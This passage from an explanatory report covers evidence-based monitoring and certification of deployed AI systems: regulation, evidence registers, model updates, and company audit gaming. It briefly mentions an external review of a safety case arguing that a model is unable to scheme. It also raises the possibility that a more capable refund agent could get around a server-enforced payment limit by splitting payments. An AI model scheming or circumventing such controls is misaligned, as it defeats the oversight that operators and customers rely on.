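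The guidance isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. Missing evidence therefore matters most when it has contributed to one of these problems.

Federal agencies have stricter instructions for their own AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" uses, such as AI whose output is a main basis for deciding who receives a public benefit. Agencies must test these systems before use, then monitor them for changes in their performance, the systems themselves and their surroundings. Agencies had a year to adopt the required practices. An agency that can't meet them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Missing evidence is therefore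 a reason to stop, although the official who can waive the rule works for the agency that wants to use the system.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to manage risks throughout a model's life and to monitor safety incidents. The government can order a developer to correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (about $20,000), a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model.

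### A plan, its operation and proof

A company can comply with a duty to monitor without showing that its system is safe. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to assess applications to pay in instalments, and decides that the agent may misjudge at most 1 in 100. Its monitoring plan requires reviewers to read 200 random applications a month. An inspector can check that the plan exists and names someone responsible, but those checks don't show whether the agent stays within the limit.

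The inspector then asks for records from March and sees that reviewers read all 200 applications within a week and found no errors. This shows that the shop followed its plan, but not that the agent meets its limit. As with refunds, showing the latter would take 299 cases without an error, and reviewers who can recognise one.

| What the shop claims | What an inspector would need to see |
|---|---|
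| It has a monitoring plan | The document, with indicators, thresholds and owners |
| It operates the plan | Dated reviews, working monitors, and a response to each alarm |
| The condition holds | Enough reliable evidence that the error rate is at most 1% |

Article 72 requires the provider to collect data and evaluate compliance as well as write a plan. But it doesn't set a sample size, a confidence level or a maximum error rate for the evaluation. The same values would make little sense for both exam marking and medical scans, so technical standards and regulators will have to supply the detail.

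They will also have to monitor models before the right answers are available. Solozobov points out that neither the AI Act nor the 2011 banking guidance explained how to do this. The new banking guidance says only that the approach depends partly on the available data. In consumer credit, according to Solozobov, it can take 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repays. A lender could therefore produce monthly monitoring reports for a year before it knew whether most of its decisions were right.

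The six-month minimum for keeping logs can also be too short. If the shop deletes its logs after six months and a customer defaults after eighteen, the shop may no longer be able to find out why the agent made the credit decision. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, which for credit decisions would usually mean keeping logs for longer than six months, if data protection law allows it.

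### How the law treats missing records

Unlike an engineer, a court has to decide a case even when evidence is missing, so laws determine which side then loses.

Under the AI Act, the provider has to demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. The Omnibus strengthens this requirement for systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, mainly those in which the same company or group develops both the model and the product. The office can order a company to keep any data the office needs for an investigation. It can also fine a company for incomplete answers, and impose a further penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company withholds information. An order to keep data doesn't help if the data was never recorded, as could happen with the agent's phone calls.

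The EU's new product liability directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, helps people injured by defective products, including software. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption can apply if a product lacks logging that the law requires, since a company could otherwise protect itself by never creating the records.

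US federal courts distinguish between losing records through carelessness and losing them to conceal evidence. When a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. It may presume the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them. The same distinction applied to the shop's logs, where routine deletion differed from deletion just after a complaint.

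A legal presumption puts the burden of uncertainty on the party that could have kept the record, though it doesn't make a failure more likely to have happened. Shifting the burden this way is reasonable for a company that controls its own logs, but less so for a small shop whose supplier never gave it access to them.

### What continuous certification would add

Many existing schemes check compliance at intervals. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. Companies can be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for how they manage AI. The certificate is usually valid for three years, with a smaller audit each year. It covers the company's procedures, so it doesn't establish that a particular agent makes few mistakes. In the EU, an outside body's certificate for a high-risk system can last four or five years. Most providers of systems for the listed high-risk uses assess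 themselves, though, and outside bodies are involved mainly in biometrics.

Dussert calls the belief that a system stays compliant after a one-time assessment the "compliance fiction", and proposes determining compliance from continuous measurements instead. A certificate based on this idea would apply to one configured system. It would be valid while recent evidence supported each condition, and its status would become unresolved if the supplier replaced the model or the monitor stopped working.

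The main benefit is faster detection. Suppose the refund agent's violation rate rises from 0.8% to 1.9% at a random time between two annual audits. Even if the next audit is certain to find the problem, detection takes six months on average, during which the agent makes about 660 extra violations. The shop's monthly review, with an alarm at 5 violations, detects the problem in about three months on average, after about 330 extra violations. Customers and regulators could also see when the evidence had become too old, which they can't tell from an annual certificate.

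A continuous certificate is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Dussert's automated judges often disagreed with the expected answers, and a certificate based on them would look up to date while being wrong. The company also controls the data, so it could leave out a troublesome product. Independent auditors would still have to plant violations, check for missing cases and decide whether the conditions were the right ones. They would spend less time reading old cases and more time testing the monitor.

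It would also need rules for short interruptions. If the shop's certificate lapsed whenever a log server failed for ten minutes, customers would learn to ignore the certificate's status.

### The dispute over burden

Regulators argue that they can't protect people from failures they don't know about. The company has the logs, but it may not notice a failure itself, as the cases in the previous section show. Incident reports also let an authority link failures at different companies to a shared cause, such as the same model update.

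Companies reply that documents and reviews cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the 2011 guidance led banks to invest heavily in regular validation and documentation. Industry feedback and recent OCC comments suggested that people applied it more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. The European Union gave similar reasons for its delay, saying that standards and national authorities weren't ready and that the burden was heavier than expected.

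Some of this burden comes from poor preparation by governments, and a delay is a sensible response. A company that has to build its monitoring before the standards exist may have to build it twice. But the delay also means at least another year without the logs and reports that would show whether the rules are needed. The EU says it hasn't reduced the level of protection, which may be true of the final rules but not of the period before they apply.

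Small companies have a stronger complaint, because the number of cases needed to support a claim hardly depends on a company's size. Reading 299 cases at ten minutes each takes about 50 hours, whether those cases are a small sample of a shop's 10,000 a month or nearly all of its 300. The Omnibus lets small companies simplify their documents, but that doesn't reduce the number of cases they need. A small shop could give its agent less authority, for example by having staff approve every refusal, so that approving the agent depends on a weaker claim about it.

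Privacy is a harder problem, because more complete logs contain more information about customers. To find out whether its agent treats ethnic groups differently, the shop may need to know customers' ethnicity, which EU law normally forbids it to process. The Omnibus now allows the shop to process this data to detect and correct bias, if doing so is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The shop must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and may not give other parties access.

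These limits protect customers but make the result hard to verify. An outside auditor may be unable to recalculate the shop's figures because the data no longer exist or the shop can't share them. The shop should therefore keep its method, the totals and its reasons for using the data. It could also have someone independent within the company check the calculation before it deletes the data.

Neither side has good figures. The EU cites consultations and Orrick cites feedback from banks, but neither gives a cost per system or an estimate of the harm that monitoring prevented. American Banker reports that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. This may be weak evidence for more oversight, because hardly anyone used such systems in 2021 and the number of lawsuits could still be modest.

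The cost also depends on the kind of evidence. Once the software exists, recording the model version and the rule behind each decision costs little. Expert review costs much more and exposes more personal information. A regulator could reasonably require basic records from every provider of a high-risk system, and larger reviews of random samples only where a mistake could do serious harm or where the records show signs of a problem.

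## What should be done when evidence expires, goes missing or turns against the system?

US federal agencies must stop using a high-impact AI system they can't monitor unless they obtain a waiver. Most organisations, however, have to decide for themselves what to do when the evidence for a system runs out. R-BED, the framework proposed by Srivastava, has them decide first what the evidence shows and then what to do about it.

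### Four statuses and five decisions

Under R-BED, an organisation gives each claim about its system one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Adequate evidence backs the claim, for the versions, period and conditions tested | No violations in 299 random cases from all channels |
| Refuted | Evidence shows that the system broke a requirement | 6 violations in 200 random cases |
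| Unresolved | The evidence is too thin, too old or incomplete | No violations in 200 cases, or nobody has reviewed the phone calls |
| Not applicable | Someone has written down, for others to check, why the claim doesn't concern this system | A claim about phone calls, when the agent answers only chats |

Srivastava insists that an unresolved claim does not mean a system is safe. Under Srivastava's rules, an organisation may not fully deploy a system while a claim about severe or irreversible harm, or about breaking an absolute prohibition, is unresolved. The rules don't forbid deployment when the unresolved claim is about moderate harm.

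The shop could therefore keep using an agent whose 1% condition is unresolved, if it classes a wrong refund as moderate harm. It couldn't keep using the agent if nobody knew whether it shows customers each other's accounts, because the shop can't undo a disclosure. Nor could the shop put disclosure in a less serious class on the grounds that it has a good control, since the class depends on the harm that could occur without controls.

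The organisation then chooses one of five decisions:

- **Deploy:** use the system within stated limits until a stated date.
- **Restrict:** use it only under tighter limits, for example on its tasks, customers or payments.
- **Escalate:** pass the decision to someone with more authority, and meanwhile allow nothing new.
- **Remediate:** fix the fault and have someone independent retest it before extending the system's use.
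- **Stop:** withdraw the system or one of its abilities, for a time or for good.

Running the agent for only 5% of customers would put fewer people at risk, but each of those customers would face the same risk as before. So when a claim about serious harm is refuted or unresolved, Srivastava allows restricted use only if a tested control outside the model blocks that particular harm.

He also suggests default responses to unfavourable evidence. Repeated near misses lead to remediation. If a control against serious harm fails a retest, the decision goes to a higher authority, and if no other barrier exists, the system stops. These rules only check the organisation's records, so an organisation with poor tests could follow all of them and still run a bad agent.

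### When evidence expires

R-BED includes a register of evidence. Each entry lists the claim, the exact configuration that produced the evidence, the components it depends on, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. An approval can't outlast the evidence it depends on. If the shop's test of its $500 limit expires on 30 June, an approval that relies on the test must end by then.

Nobody has a good method for choosing these dates. Srivastava suggests that approvals last at most 90 days for the most serious risks and a year for the least serious, but he didn't derive these figures from data. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask developers to justify the period. According to Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, the company assumes that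 models it develops before the next regular test lack that capability too. The external reviewers worry that the company is working during that time to add abilities that could undermine the safety case. They want the case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

An expiry date is still useful as a backstop against changes nobody recorded. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The paper warns that this figure isn't an estimate of how many pathology tools will decline.

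### What a major model update does to the evidence

When a component changes, the effect on each piece of evidence depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence depends on that component. These are Srivastava's defaults:

| Dependence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
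| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a *review*, a person confirms that the evidence still applies. If a *retest* is required, the organisation may rely on the old evidence for its existing approval until a fixed deadline, but not for any new decision. *Invalid* evidence no longer counts, and any claim that relied on it becomes unresolved. If nobody recorded what a piece of evidence depends on, any change larger than a patch requires a retest.

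Suppose the supplier replaces the refund agent's model with a new generation. The shop's register might look like this:

| Evidence | Dependence on the agent's model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release and reviewed live cases | Critical | Invalid |
| Measured sensitivity of the automated judge | Relevant, because the new model may make different mistakes | Retest |
| Forced attempts to exceed the $500 limit | Peripheral, because the server checks every payment | Review |
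| Share of planted errors that staff catch | Peripheral | Review |
| Comparison of the log with the bank's records | None | No effect |

The 1% condition is now unresolved, and the shop has to start counting clean cases from zero. The limits on payments still hold if an engineer confirms that the new model can pay only through the same server. Whoever approved the agent has to decide again whether to approve it, and could limit it to answering questions and proposing decisions while staff approve every refund and refusal.

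This restriction would also replace the lost evidence quickly. At 330 cases a day, staff would check 299 cases within a day, compared with six weeks at the usual 200 reviews a month. The labels would be weak evidence if staff accepted the agent's proposals without checking them, so the shop should plant some errors among them. The shop could also go back to the old model, if the supplier still offers it, because the evidence for that configuration still applies.

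Srivastava works through a similar update to his own invented refund agent and gets a different result. He assumes that the evidence for the server's limit depends critically on the model, so a major update makes it invalid. Either choice is defensible, because the server can enforce the limit without the model's cooperation, but a more capable model might find a way around it, such as splitting a payment. The result therefore depends on how the register records the dependency. The shop should record these dependencies before any update arrives, and shouldn't leave the choice to people who want to avoid a retest.

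His example also contains a stricter rule, under which the agent's permission to operate lapses after any change of model version, whatever status the table gives the evidence. The agent would then have to stop until someone signed a new authorisation, and that decision couldn't rely on evidence still waiting for a retest.

### How small changes escape the table

A patch leads to at most a review, and only when the dependence is critical. Many small changes can therefore add up without a retest. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and asks each organisation to set a limit on the total.

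People also have to judge the size of a change before they know its effect. For example, the two-sentence instruction that lowered one of Claude Code's evaluation scores would have looked like a patch to many engineers.

The shop could treat every tenth patch as a major change and rerun its tests on the whole system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* suggests supporting an update by comparing the new configuration with a prior one. The shop should compare against the version it last approved in full, not the previous patch.

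### Two other ways to decide

R-BED mostly depends on someone reporting a change. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) instead proposes measuring how far a robot's behaviour and surroundings, for example in a warehouse or hospital, have drifted from those its certificate covers. A collision or excessive force triggers an immediate safety response. A severe decline in one ability narrows what the robot may do, and a slight decline in a combined score leads to milder measures, such as closer supervision. A single bad reading of an ability doesn't count until someone confirms it, because otherwise faulty sensors would gradually take away all of the robot's authority. Only people can expand that authority, although it can be reduced automatically.

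Eide and Holt treat a change in the surroundings differently. If the robot is the same but its warehouse has a new layout, they call for a new certification but no cut in the robot's authority. This addresses the cause but may leave people exposed until the certification is complete. When the voucher campaign raises the refund agent's violation rate to 1.9%, the shop needs to approve the agent for the new mix of requests, and it should send bundles to staff until then. ARC-2 would allow this cut in the agent's authority once measured performance fell far enough, but the shop's monthly reviews take about three months on average to detect that decline.

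In a September 2026 proposal for AI tools that check software for security faults, Lupo and colleagues recalculate the status whenever relevant evidence, rules or circumstances change. A new model, prompt or code repository makes the old evidence inadmissible. The status is inconclusive if evidence is missing or no result arrives within a fixed time. The organisation's policy may then allow the software change as a recorded exception instead of blocking it.

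| | What triggers reassessment | Missing evidence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava | A changed component, an expiry date, an incident or a crossed threshold | Unresolved, which rules out full deployment if the possible harm is severe or irreversible | No, only worked through with invented numbers |
| Eide and Holt | Measured distance from certified behaviour or surroundings | Left open | No |
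| Lupo and colleagues | New evidence, a new policy, or a changed model or setting | Inconclusive, then a block or a recorded exception | Only for speed and expected status changes, on one computer |

The test by Lupo and colleagues used results from 80 runs of one security tool, half with each of two models. A stricter policy changed the status from "pass with exceptions" to "fail" on the same evidence, and switching models changed it to "inconclusive", as intended. Updating 1,000 copies of the calculation took at most 1.62 seconds, within the 5-second limit.

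ARC-2's gap is more serious because no distance can be calculated from a missing measurement. If a programmer substitutes the last known value, a robot with a failed sensor will appear unchanged. Eide and Holt's company develops governance tools, but they call the lack of evidence the framework's most important gap.

### Stop, or continue within limits?

Suppose the shop needs three days to retest the new model. If it switches the agent off, staff must handle about 1,000 cases. At ten minutes a case and $30 an hour, that costs $5,000. If the agent stays on and its violation rate rises from 0.8% to 3%, it makes 22 extra mistakes, which cost $1,100 at $50 each. Switching the agent off is cheaper only if the rate rises by more than 10 percentage points.

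The shop can't rule out such a rise until it has tested the model, so it needs a cap on the damage that holds even if the model gets everything wrong. With the present approval limit of $100, wrongful payments over 1,000 cases could total at most $100,000. Lowering the limit to $20 would reduce that maximum to $20,000, but staff would have more refunds to approve. Wrongful refusals need a separate remedy, such as having a person check each refusal that week.

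Stopping a clinical tool can harm patients. Some hospitals use software that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors can do the examination without it, but perhaps not as well as before the software arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study, led by Budzyń, of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their hospitals introduced such software, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. If relying on the software caused this decline, switching it off would leave 60 more patients in every 1,000 with an undetected adenoma than before the hospitals had it.

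The cause is uncertain, because the patients or the season may also have differed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial with 5,013 examinations, found no significant loss of skill after doctors had used such software. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using it, with their detection rate rising from 31.9% to 39.5%. The benefit to patients is less certain than these rates suggest. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, the software leads doctors to remove more harmless growths, and no randomised trial has yet shown that it prevents cancer or deaths.

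A hospital that loses its monitoring data for a week therefore has reason to keep the software on while experts check some of the recordings. It has much less reason to keep it on if the evidence shows that the software is distracting doctors from real growths. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, with a plan for returning to an earlier version. The hospital should also measure how well its doctors work without the software, for example on one day a month, so that it knows what would happen if it switched the software off. The shop needs to do the same if its staff haven't decided an ordinary refund for a year.

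Stopping a system partway through a task can also cause harm. Eide and Holt describe a robot that loses its authorisation while lifting a patient from a bed into a wheelchair. If it froze, it could injure the patient. They propose that it slow down, return the patient to a supported position and ask a person to take over. If the shop cuts off the refund agent after it has cancelled an order but before it has returned the money, the customer has neither the goods nor the money, so staff should finish any open cases.

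### Do strict rules stop useful systems over small gaps?

They can, if every gap has the same consequence. A log server that fails for an hour loses about 14 of the shop's 10,000 monthly cases. Even if the agent broke the rules in all 14, they would add only 0.14 percentage points to the violation rate. If the upper bound for the other cases is 0.85%, the condition still holds. The shop can therefore define a small gap as one that couldn't change the conclusion even in the worst case. Losing a whole day of logs could add 3.3 points, so that gap would not count as small.

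The response also depends on whether the evidence is lost or only late. If the judge failed but the cases are still in the log, the shop can run the judge on them the next morning.

The proposals allow retest deadlines, restricted use and exceptions for gaps in between. Srivastava requires each exception to have a reason, an approver and an expiry date, and granting one doesn't change the status of any claim. These measures answer much of the complaint, but a manager who renews the same exception every month has in effect abolished the rule. The organization should count renewals and refer the second to someone more senior.

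### Who gains from not looking?

Organisations that look harder for failures usually find more of them. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* compares how often hospitals found blood clots in patients with severe head injuries. Doctors who looked for clots only when they had a clinical reason recorded them in 5.5% of patients. One hospital group that scanned patients on the seventh day found clots in 15.1%, and one that scanned twice a week found clots in 20.7%. The patients may have differed, but a ranking by recorded clots would still have made the hospitals that scanned least look best. *Beyond the operating room* cites a similar result for surgery, where better audits were associated with higher recorded infection rates.

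Legal liability can make this worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It cites signs of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same with AI.

Part of the remedy is to judge by the upper confidence bound instead of the number of violations. Suppose one shop reviews 200 cases and finds 3 violations, while another reviews 20 and finds none. The second shop found fewer violations, but the upper bound on its true violation rate is 13.9%, compared with 3.8% for the first. Under R-BED, both results are unresolved at a 1% limit, though the first is closer to being resolved.

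However, this doesn't remove the incentive completely. If a shop reads more cases and proves that its agent breaks the rules too often, the claim is refuted and the shop has to act. If it stops reading, the claim stays unresolved, and the shop may face no consequences when the harm is moderate. The consequences of leaving a claim unresolved therefore need to grow over time. For example, the limit on refunds the agent can issue without approval could halve each month until the shop has enough evidence.

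A company can also choose what an outside auditor sees. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure in each of twelve rounds, and an auditor who checks some of them. If the company knows which rounds will be checked, it can report honestly in those and exaggerate in the others. It can also supply so few cases that the auditor cannot distinguish an exaggeration from chance. By the paper's formula, with no extra tolerance, an exaggeration of 5 percentage points on a rate of about 40% is detectable in a sample of 1,000 but not in a sample of 100.

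Random dates help against the first trick only if the auditor keeps them secret, and a minimum sample size helps against the second. The simulated auditor could also start checking every round after finding something suspicious, but this didn't work against the company that knew the regular dates, because the regular checks never found anything. Burnat and Davidson used no data from real companies, so their results show which tricks are possible, not how common they are.

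Organisations also need a reason to report what they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbor" rules, under which a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, reports it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or none. The rules exclude some serious cases and those involving bad faith. Eide and Holt similarly argue that operators will try to avoid detection if suspension is permanent. Their robots can regain authority in steps, starting with a period in which a person confirms every consequential action.

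### How to find out whether a rule improves decisions

Research on this question has hardly begun. *Beyond Component Testing* classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and found that only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about his framework, and nobody has tested any of them.

One of them is that his rules block decisions that experts independently judge unsupported, without blocking many that they judge supported. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by collecting, say, 200 past decisions to deploy a system and having experts who don't know R-BED or the outcomes judge each one. Suppose the experts judge 60 unsupported. If the rules block 50 of those 60 and only 10 of the other 140, they agree well with the experts. If the rules block 90 of the 140, they would stop most of the systems that the experts would allow.

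Agreement with experts doesn't show that fewer people come to harm. For example, a US programme fines hospitals for high rates of certain complications. *Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate of Admitting Facility Does Not Predict Mortality* reports that the rate of the targeted complications fell from 99 to 86 per 1,000 hospital stays between 2014 and 2017. But other studies it cites found that deaths within 30 days didn't decline after the fines began, and that the targeted measures improved no more than others. Many of the complications may rarely be fatal, so death rates could fail to reflect a real improvement. Even so, a fall in the figure that hospitals are fined for is weak evidence that patients are better off.

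A convincing study would randomly assign some organisations to follow the rule and leave the others with their usual practice. Independent reviewers would then examine random cases from both groups with equal effort, since organisations under the rule may look harder for violations and so record more of them. The reviewers would also have to count the harm done when the rule stopped systems unnecessarily.

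Such a study would need about 7,700 labelled cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 1.5% to 1%. At 200 cases per shop, that is about 39 shops using the rule and 39 without it, and more if violations tend to cluster within shops.
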